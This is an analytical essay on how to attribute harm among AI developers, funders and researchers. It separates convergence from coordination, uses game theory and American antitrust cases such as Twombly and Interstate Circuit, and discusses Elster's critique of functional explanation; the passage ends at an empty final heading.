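# Attributing Harm When AI Developers' Incentives Converge Without Coordination

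## What it means to say that AI firms, funders and researchers cause harm without a plan

A structural critique traces a harm to the way many actors' incentives and constraints fit together, not to one actor's bad intent. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry often make this kind of argument. A typical example is *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website. It separates faults of the technology, such as models that mix up facts, from problems of "incentives in a capitalist system", such as who bears the energy costs and whether publishers lose revenue. One of its examples is an AI assistant that could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or could lead the practice's managers to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. According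 to the essay, market incentives decide which of these happens, and the second can happen without anyone wishing patients harm.

Managers in a thousand practices could each make that choice without speaking to one another. This is convergence, in which several actors behave alike because each has its own reasons to do so. Coordination means that they act by agreement, or on a shared expectation that the others will do their part. A critic who alleges a conspiracy alleges coordination, but most structural critiques depend only on convergence.

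### The actors and their incentives

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one action more attractive than another. Critiques of AI mostly concern the incentives of developers, funders and researchers.

Developers, the companies that train large AI models, need customers and capital. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Amodei accepts part of this diagnosis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

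Investors gain when the companies they own become more valuable, and by mid-2026 roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) gave three reasons to expect investment to stay with the current way of building AI. The alternatives are unproven, they take longer to pay off, and switching could strand the infrastructure and workforce that developers have already paid for. They acknowledged that rising computing costs push somewhat the other way by making cheaper methods more attractive. Philanthropic funders seek progress on causes they have chosen rather than a financial return, which gives researchers who depend on their grants a reason to work on those causes.

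Researchers want publications, positions, influence and pay. Karpf noted that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. He concluded that an outside evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for a job there. He based this prediction on incentives, and only the later careers of such evaluators could confirm it.

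Convergence can also be benign. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He compares this effect to the invisible hand, Adam Smith's metaphor for good results that nobody planned. The comparison doesn't quite fit, since Amodei plans the first step himself. The evidence is also his own account, and as an Anthropic executive he has an interest in people believing it.

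### Four claims that critics run together

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had spent six months on its model GPT-4 but had only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted. Its report covered one company and gave a motive, but did not show that anyone was harmed. If several firms did the same, a critic could make four different claims.

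| Claim | What it asserts | In the testing example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm claim | The actors' separate conduct together causes a given harm | Dangerous flaws reach the public because firms test for days | Longer tests of the same models find no more flaws |
| Benefit claim | A practice serves the interests of certain actors | Firms that test briefly win customers and investment | Firms that test briefly do no better than firms that test for months |
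| Persistence claim | The practice continues because it serves those interests | Tests stay short because short tests pay | Tests stay just as short once they no longer pay |
| Responsibility claim | Named actors are answerable for the harm | The executives who cut the tests should answer for the damage | The executives could not have known of the danger, or had no acceptable alternative |

The claim that firms cause harm can be true even if the claim that they benefit is false. If every firm cuts its tests by the same amount, all release earlier, none gains ground on the others, and all suffer when a faulty model hurts someone. Yet any firm that went back to long tests on its own would lose customers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The cut leaves each firm better off than if it alone tested slowly, but no better off than if all firms did. "Benefit" is therefore ambiguous,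 and a critic who uses the word has to say which comparison they mean.

The benefit claim can also be true when the persistence claim is false. Short tests may save a firm money, but perhaps they are short because automated tools now finish the work in days. The firm would then keep them short even if speed earned it nothing. Now suppose the persistence claim is true, because investors abandon any firm that tests for months. A test engineer who works carefully in the days allowed, and who has warned the managers that the time is too short, takes part in the practice but is not answerable for its results. Responsibility can also exist without persistence. A company that promised the public six months of tests and broke that promise for a single launch may have to answer for that launch.

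Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, partly because the government would be making rivals do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf's argument can be right even if Amodei did not make the proposals in order to benefit Anthropic.

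Karpf also predicted that the proposals would be open to revision whenever they got in Anthropic's way, a claim that later events could disprove. About ten weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence against Karpf's prediction. But if cautious conduct attracts recruits, as Amodei maintains, a critic could argue that the delay benefits Anthropic too. To avoid explaining any outcome this way, the critic has to say beforehand which conduct would not benefit the company.

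### Causing, explaining and being to blame

The simplest way to test whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the second would still have happened without the first. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Most arguments about causes begin with this test, but it misleads when more causes are present than were needed to produce the harm.

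A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows how causing harm, explaining it and being to blame for it differ. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recounted that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

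The crash would probably not have happened with the brake on, so switching it off was a cause. Explaining why the engineers switched it off requires a second counterfactual, that they would have left it on if their unit had not been under threat and they had had no rivals to look bad against. This is harder to check, because it requires evidence about what the engineers were thinking or a comparison with teams whose jobs were safe. Blame also depends on factors such as what the engineers knew, what else they could have done and what they owed to people on the road. Pressure from above may reduce the engineers' share of the blame, or increase the share of those who applied the pressure, without eliminating either. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) similarly argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that a developer is probably at least partly to blame when a system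 causes harm, and that economic incentives and company culture probably play large roles as well.

Counterfactuals also differ in what they change. Switching on one brake would have prevented one crash, but it would have done much less to reduce the chance that another team, under similar pressure, would give up safety for appearances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were addressing this wider risk when they wrote that in many situations the level of risk stays much the same after one agent changes course. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

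The claim that no AI company can slow down alone is also a counterfactual. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies endorsed it in a July 2026 petition, citing "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic's delay shows that one company can put off a training run by six weeks, but it is too short and too recent to show how much a six-month delay would hurt a company.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under different incentives, so people compare cases instead, and the comparison is reliable only if the cases are similar in other respects. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* contrasts American firms, which keep training ever larger models at enormous cost, with Chinese developers, who build smaller and cheaper ones in "a different political and economic system". But the United States also restricts China's access to advanced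 chips, as the essay mentions, and a chip shortage would encourage developers to build smaller and cheaper models under any economic system.

### "Structural risk" and its several meanings

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article brought structural thinking into AI governance under that name. Analysts at the time usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and they proposed adding a structural perspective. On this view, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it helps states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, for example, even a government with purely defensive aims has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Existing competition can also change how people build and use AI, as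 it did at Uber.

They offered a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Other writers soon made it a third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side as things for organisations to manage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) keeps only half of the idea, the harm that AI does by changing its environment, and leaves out the pressures on developers that most critics of the industry care about. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defined the category much more broadly, to include structural causes, causes that lie in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between them. One of his examples of a structural cause is a competitor releasing an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional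 Logics* (2026), a structural risk is a drawback that comes with a type of institution, as monopoly does with the corporation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which arise from widespread deployment. Two people who disagree about how much AI risk is structural may therefore only be using different definitions.

Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, give the most exact definition. They define structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented. The Uber crash, a main illustration in the 2019 article, falls outside this definition because one working brake would have prevented it. A figure in Shah and colleagues' paper describes structural risks differently,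 as harms for which "no single agent is at fault", but this claim about blame does not follow from the definition. If ten companies release models without the same safeguard, and criminals can use any of the ten, adding the safeguard at one company would have prevented little harm, but all ten companies may still be at fault.

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change, and that calling it an "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, replied that calling it "structural" seemed to him to excuse them more, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Both words describe how a harm came about,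 so neither can settle who is to blame.

### Why the distinctions matter

Some critics take short safety tests as proof that a company is greedy and long ones as proof that it wants good publicity. No finding could refute such a critique. It also gives no guidance on remedies, because recommending a remedy means claiming that the harm would shrink if a particular thing changed. The essay on Schneier's website recommends, among other reforms, strong enforcement of antitrust law. That would help if the harm comes from a few companies holding too much power, but if it comes from rivalry that shortens safety tests, adding more rivals could make it worse.

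The opposite error is to demand proof of a conspiracy before holding anyone to account, which would excuse every harm that nobody planned. One alternative is the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, which is unjust disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. Another is negligence law, under which liability depends on care and does not require a plan. Amodei endorses that standard for his own industry. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that AI companies should answer for the damage they do if they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault.

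*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, warns that spreading responsibility over many actors can create an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is shared so widely that no one holds it. The experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, and moderate to high responsibility for many risks to the companies that deploy AI, infrastructure providers and users. These ratings record where experts think responsibility should lie, not how much of any particular harm each group caused.

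## Agreement, imitation and separate decisions: how to tell why firms act alike

Similar conduct does not establish that AI firms acted without coordination, although most structural critiques of the industry assume it. If four developers shorten their safety tests in the same year, at least five processes could have caused this, and each tends to leave different evidence.

The managers may have made an express agreement, which means they communicated with each other and committed to a course of action, such as testing every new model for two weeks. Emails, minutes or a witness can prove it.

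Under tacit coordination, firms make no promises to each other, but each keeps to a course because it expects its rivals to do the same and to respond if it stops. The evidence for this is conditional behaviour, where what one firm does depends on what its rivals do. Some developers even state such conditions in advance, in safety policies that let them relax a safeguard if a rival goes without it.

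A firm imitates a leader because the leader seems to know something or because customers have come to expect what the leader offers. The leader need not care whether anyone follows. Imitators usually act after a delay and often copy incidental details along with the useful ones. Imitation can be hard to distinguish from agreement. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He may have been copying a good idea or accepting an offer.

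Firms may also respond separately to a shared condition. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes one such condition: buyers usually cannot judge how safe an AI system is. They therefore cannot pay more for a safer one, and every developer has less reason to spend money on safety. If this explains the short tests, a developer whose customers can inspect its systems should test for longer than the others.

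The last possibility is a common influence, such as an investor, funder or pool of staff that several firms share. If this is the cause, only the firms that share the influence should act alike. Staff can carry habits and ideas between companies without anyone sending an instruction. For example, Askell worked at OpenAI when the 2019 paper appeared and later moved to Anthropic.

Express agreement and tacit coordination count as coordination, while imitation and separate responses to a shared condition count as convergence. A common influence can produce either. An investor who presses two companies for higher returns gives each its own reason to hurry, but an investor who assures each that the other will wait is coordinating them. Firms can also act alike for several of these reasons, at once or in turn, as when they copy a practice for years and then write it into an industry standard.

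### Two games between two labs

Game theory helps show which kinds of similar conduct can be explained only by coordination. Suppose two labs each choose caution or haste without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what each lab earns in two games, in arbitrary units. One is the prisoner's dilemma, described earlier for safety tests. The other is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone.

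| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs cautious | 3 each | 4 each |
| One hasty, one cautious | 4 for the hasty lab, 0 for the cautious lab | 3 for the hasty lab, 0 for the cautious lab |
| Both labs hasty | 1 each | 1 each |

Two AI labs in a prisoner's dilemma can each hurry or be cautious. If its rival is cautious, a lab earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by being cautious. If its rival hurries, it earns 1 by hurrying and 0 by being cautious. Hurrying is better whatever the rival does, so both labs hurry and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by being cautious. An observer who sees them hurry learns nothing about whether they talked, because they would have hurried either way.

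In this game, joint caution needs an explanation, which could be an agreement, a regulation or repeated play. Suppose the labs play many rounds, and each stays cautious until the other hurries, then hurries in every round after that. A lab that hurries first gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. Staying cautious is worthwhile if the lab values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. The labs can sustain this without communicating, but only if each can see what the other does. Most safety testing happens out of sight, so tacit coordination on caution is fragile. Outside evaluators could therefore help sustain caution, as well as find flaws, by showing each lab what the other does.

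In the stag hunt, each lab does best by matching its rival. Against a cautious rival, caution earns 4 and haste earns 3. Against a hasty rival, caution earns 0 and haste earns 1. If the rival is cautious with probability p, caution earns 4p on average and haste earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Caution is better when p is above one half, so two labs with identical payoffs may end up both cautious or both hasty depending on what they expect of each other.

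Small changes in the payoffs or the number of rivals can make labs much less likely to choose caution. If a lone cautious lab lost 2 instead of earning 0, it would need to be more than 75% confident that its rival would be cautious too. Adding rivals has a similar effect. With four rivals, each independently 80% likely to be cautious, the chance that all four are cautious is only 41%. If one hasty rival is enough to undo the benefit of caution, a lab may still hurry even when it thinks each rival will probably be cautious.

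In the stag hunt, too, the fact that both labs rush is not evidence that they agreed to, since fear of each other is enough to make them do it. The games differ more in their remedies. In a stag hunt, a believable announcement could move both labs to caution, because neither would gain by rushing once both were cautious. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by rushing, so the labs need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty.

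Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and all five appear in these numbers. High trust means a high p. Shared upside concerns what the labs earn when both are cautious, and shared downside concerns what they earn when both are hasty. Low exposure means that a lone cautious lab loses little, and low advantage means that a lone hasty lab gains little. They also acknowledged that being first may be worth less than people assume, because latecomers can benefit from the leader's research. If so, the prisoner's dilemma may turn into a stag hunt. They warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. This makes particular sense in a stag hunt, because a lab that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to cut them too.

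It is not clear which game AI developers are playing. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic indicated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company also claimed that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. An offer to slow down if others do fits both games, but only a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still hurry once it was confident that its rivals were being cautious. Anthropic's six-week delay counts somewhat against a pure prisoner's dilemma, unless it set the company back very little.

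### How American courts infer an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies only when firms have made an agreement. Cartels seldom put their agreements in writing, so judges have spent decades deciding when they may infer an agreement from firms' behaviour.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore complained that every major film distributor had refused to give it new releases. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for the distributors, holding that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, even when each firm knows what the others are doing. Each distributor had a reason of its own to refuse, because the downtown cinemas drew larger audiences.

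In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for some twenty years to keep US prices low enough to drive the American firms out of business. The Supreme Court held that, to reach a trial, the plaintiffs needed evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the Japanese firms had acted independently. It also found the alleged plan implausible, since the firms would have accepted years of certain losses for monopoly profits that might never come. Plaintiffs need stronger evidence of a conspiracy when the defendants had little motive to form one.

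In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court applied similar reasoning to the complaint that opens a lawsuit. Consumers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to obstruct newcomers and to stay out of one another's territories. The Court ordered the case dismissed because the complaint contained no facts that made an agreement plausible. Each company would have resisted newcomers out of self-interest. These former monopolists might also have kept to their own territories because they expected their neighbours to do the same, which is lawful even though an economist could call it tacit coordination.

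To get past these obstacles, plaintiffs point to "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. In the *Flat Glass* case (2004), a federal appeals court named three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and traditional evidence of a conspiracy, such as communication between rivals. The second, which means conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, matters most for comparing firms' reasons. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas showing older films. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the invitation and the distributors' compliance, without evidence that they had spoken to one another.

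The *Flat Glass* judges recognised a weakness in evidence that a firm acted against its own interest. In a market with few sellers, raising prices is unprofitable unless the others follow, but each seller may raise them because it expects the others to do so. Such evidence can therefore distinguish coordination from independent decisions, but not an express agreement from tacit coordination. To tell those two apart, judges rely mostly on signs that the firms communicated.

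In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab earns 0 if it is cautious alone and 3 if its rival is cautious too. Joint caution therefore resembles a cartel's restraint, and AI companies now face a lawsuit over caution. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The subscribers argue that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

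The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. The leaders of the other three companies publicly supported the essay the same day. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

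The sequence resembles *Interstate Circuit*, with an essay in place of the letter. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it confirms that the companies communicated. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace, and Altman described the work he wanted to begin as "providing this confidence". The plaintiffs also treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, though a careful company might ask for one before deciding anything.

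### What carries over to AI policy

A policy analyst can use the courts' method well, asking what each firm would have done alone and then looking for facts that separate decisions would not explain. The courts' burden of proof does not apply, however. Judges demand strong evidence partly because wrongly punishing firms would discourage ordinary competition, and a policy analyst does not have that reason to presume independence. When a court dismisses a complaint, it has not found that the firms acted separately. The legal distinction between express and tacit coordination also matters less outside antitrust law, since either can cause harm and tort law has separate rules for firms that did not conspire.

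Antitrust lawyers also have good reason to be suspicious when rivals hold back together, but in the prisoner's dilemma doing so leaves both labs better off and may protect the public too. American law allows some agreements between competitors, and for many kinds judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether existing law can accommodate a coordinated slowdown or whether the slowdown would need special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A slowdown could be both a real safety measure and a way to keep newcomers out, so proof that the firms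 coordinated would not show whether the public gained.

### Patterns that nobody designed

If the evidence points to separate decisions, a critic still has to explain how those decisions together produced the harm. In 1978 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called accounts of this kind invisible-hand explanations. They explain a social pattern that looks planned as the result of many people pursuing their own narrower aims. She distinguished explanations that show how individual actions combine into a pattern from evolutionary ones, in which a practice survives because it serves a social role. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) sets out her account and revises it.

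Her most detailed example of the combining kind is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. It places 35 white and 35 black residents at random along a line of houses. Each resident wants only to avoid being in a racial minority among the neighbours within four houses on either side, and anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place where they would not be in a minority. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content, and the line has divided into six segregated clusters that nobody intended.

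The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city. In many American cities, white homeowners expressly agreed, in signed covenants, to bar black buyers. Similarly, a convincing story about how competition could shorten safety tests establishes only that no agreement was necessary. To show that competition did shorten them, the critic needs evidence for each step, including what managers believed and wanted when they decided.

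In Ullmann-Margalit's account of invisible-hand explanations, the participants neither foresee nor intend the pattern they produce. That would exclude much of the AI industry, where executives such as Amodei warn publicly about the race they are running. Curren thought her condition too strict because traders, for example, may foresee that the price of beets will rise and still be unable to affect it. He required only that no person or group combine the foresight, effort and power to bring the pattern about. His version can cover AI developers who see the harm coming but cannot prevent it alone, though it fits less well once they can act as a group.

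In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that to explain a social event is to find the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He accepted that conspiracies happen but held that they seldom succeed, because other people's reactions produce results no one wanted. Someone who wants to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but helps raise them by entering the market. Popper concluded that the social sciences should mainly study such unintended effects.

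The philosopher Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that hardly anyone believes the theory Popper attacked, in which plots explain everything. Even if that theory is false, particular conspiracies can still happen, and price-fixing cartels sometimes succeed for years. Popper's argument is a good reason not to infer a plot merely because someone benefited, but it cannot show that a particular group of firms never made an agreement.

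### Where AI firms already coordinate

AI companies coordinate on some matters. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is an express agreement, but it covers only the exchange of information. Members could also use the Forum to discuss other matters, but that opportunity is weak evidence that they have agreed on them. Insiders' comments to the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened tests suggest rivalry instead.

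Common ownership also connects some of the companies. Anthropic's share filing projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares would generally carry no votes, and an entity called Founder LLC would hold 50.1% of the voting power, so neither investor could order Anthropic to hurry or wait. The stake still changes Google's incentives. If Google's own AI business took a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Google would lose about 14 cents through its shareholding, which gives it a reason to compete slightly less hard. But Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's cloud partners, and cloud providers earn more when their customers train more models, so the net effect on the pace of development is unclear.

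On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It commits the six companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* noted that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Even a voluntary commitment can coordinate what companies do. If all six hire outside auditors in the following months, the accord will be a better explanation than six separate decisions. It would not explain a slower pace of development, because its terms, as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of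 accelerating ambition*, were "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A single episode can include both separate and coordinated conduct. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). If so, the discoveries were convergent, since both companies were testing unreleased models for this ability. Their response was at least partly coordinated. They issued one text, announced that they had restricted access to the findings, and gave the same target, the first half of 2027, for moving their own systems to safer cryptography. They had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The government's call for a faster move may have led each company to that target separately. The companies are withholding the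 exact timelines of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot yet check whether they made them separately.

Some reports blur the distinction between shared interests and coordination. Analytics Insight described the response of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to attempts to copy their models both as a "convergence of interests" and as something they are learning to do together. Shared interests may explain why the three companies chose to cooperate, but once they do, their conduct is coordinated.

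The unqualified premise that AI firms act without coordination is therefore false. A critic needs a narrower premise that names the conduct and the period, such as "OpenAI shortened its safety tests before April 2025 without agreeing to do so with its rivals." Documents and witnesses could confirm or refute that claim, and the insiders' accounts support it. The talks that Lehane confirmed in September 2026 are not evidence against it, because they had begun only weeks earlier and concerned other conduct. Likewise, evidence that the companies acted separately in 2025 cannot show that they set the pace of development separately after those talks began.

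## Explaining a practice by the interests it serves, and the case against doing so

Critics often explain a practice that nobody planned by pointing to the people who gain from it. On this view, talk about AI safety continues because it benefits AI companies. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by citing one of its effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a sociologist who says the purpose of monogamy is to preserve the family structure.

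In 1949 the American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which the people involved intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of Arizona. The ceremonies did not bring rain, but Merton suggested that they had the latent function of strengthening the group by gathering its scattered members for a shared activity.

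Manifest functions need no special kind of explanation, since people often act for the results they expect. The Financial Times' sources explained OpenAI's shortened safety tests this way, saying the company wanted to keep pace with its rivals. Latent functions are harder to use as explanations, because nobody can hold a ceremony for the sake of an effect they don't know about. Solidarity can explain the Hopi ceremonies only if it somehow led people to keep holding them.

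People easily mistake a claim about what a practice does for an explanation of why it exists. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (Williams, 2004), a student of the sociologist Erik Olin Wright mentioned a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school, although social class turned out to account for the difference. Wright pointed out that even a sound version of this study would concern only the effects of breakfast. A functional explanation would have to show that children eat breakfast because it improves their results, for example because parents notice the better marks and keep serving it.

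### Elster's five conditions

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster set strict conditions for functional explanation in his criticism of Marxist social science. According to him, an effect Y on a group Z explains a practice X only if all of the following are true:

1. Y results from X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who carry out X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
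5. Y keeps X going through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

Imagine shopkeepers who set their prices by adding 50% to what they paid for the goods, because their parents did. The rule happens to bring high profits, which the shopkeepers attribute to their good service. The profitable shops open branches, whose managers learn the rule. The profits then explain why the rule is so common, although nobody adopted it to increase profits.

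If the shopkeepers had kept the rule because they knew it was profitable, the explanation would be intentional instead of functional. Either explanation would support a persistence claim, since the rule would continue because it is profitable. But an intentional explanation requires evidence of what the shopkeepers believed, while a functional one requires evidence of which shops grew and why. A critic who has shown only that the rule makes money has established a benefit claim, not a persistence claim.

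### Elster's objections

*Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986) collects essays from both sides of the dispute, including one in which Elster complained that Marxists usually stop once they have found a benefit. He argues that because an effect comes after its cause, the solidarity a ceremony produces cannot explain that same ceremony, but at most later ones. A functional explanation therefore has to concern a pattern that continues over time, and something has to connect the benefit at one point with the pattern's continuation afterwards. Without that feedback loop, the benefit may be an accident.

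Elster sketched what a complete loop might look like, with links that a historian could each check. Talented workers rise into the ruling class and make the country more prosperous. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate, so other workers try to better themselves instead of rebelling. It also creates higher positions for them, and their ambition and these openings produce more upward mobility.

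Biologists can often leave out such details, because natural selection gives them a general reason to expect a loop. Elster argued that social scientists cannot, because social conditions usually change before institutions have time to adapt to them. The AI industry is an extreme case. Many current arguments about it began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so any process that weeds out arguments that don't suit the industry has had very little time to work.

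Elster also objected that a benefit to a group does not give each member a reason to produce it. Marxists had argued that firms introduce labour-saving machinery when wages rise because this serves the interest of capital by reducing demand for labour and pushing wages back down. Elster replied that capital is not a collective actor with "eyes that see and hands that move". A firm would gain from lower wages even if only its competitors bought the machines. AI companies face the same problem if a research programme reassures the public about the whole industry, because each would prefer its rivals to pay for it.

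A third factor may also cause both the practice and the benefit. Elster took his example from the historian Paul Veyne, who studied why the poor of classical antiquity accepted their rulers. On Veyne's account, the poor resigned themselves because severe inequality left them little hope, and people tend to stop wanting what they cannot have. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, who would otherwise have needed more force. On this account, inequality both caused the resignation and made it useful, so the rulers' benefit did not explain it, even though resignation appeared wherever it would help them.

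Some theories of this kind are also impossible to refute, because theorists can make almost any policy fit by changing the time span or whose interest they mean. When a government acted against the immediate interests of capitalists, Marxists often said that it was protecting their long-term interests. Elster (1984) called this "heads I win, tails you lose" in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. A classmate of Williams summarised another example from Elster, in which a Marxist can attribute any state action to one capitalist's interest in profit, to the capitalist class's interest in restraining greedy members, or to the interest of capital itself in appearing legitimate.

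Elster thought the appeal to long-term benefits was also inconsistent. If a practice survives only through its effects on capitalists, and those effects are harmful at first, the practice should weaken or disappear before the later benefits arrive. Only someone who foresees the benefits can take "one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards". A theorist who explains a practice by its distant benefits therefore needs to find people who planned for them. Elster concluded that without evidence of a plan, the theorist ends up with a conspiracy theory.

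This argument assumes that the harm takes effect before the benefit does. A rich company can keep up an unprofitable practice for years out of habit, and if the practice later becomes profitable, the profits may sustain it from then on, without the company having planned any of this. "Conspiracy" is also too strong a word for some of the plans Elster had in mind. A company that gives up revenue this year to gain influence over next year's laws is acting on a plan without conspiring with anyone.

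### What defenders of functional explanation reply

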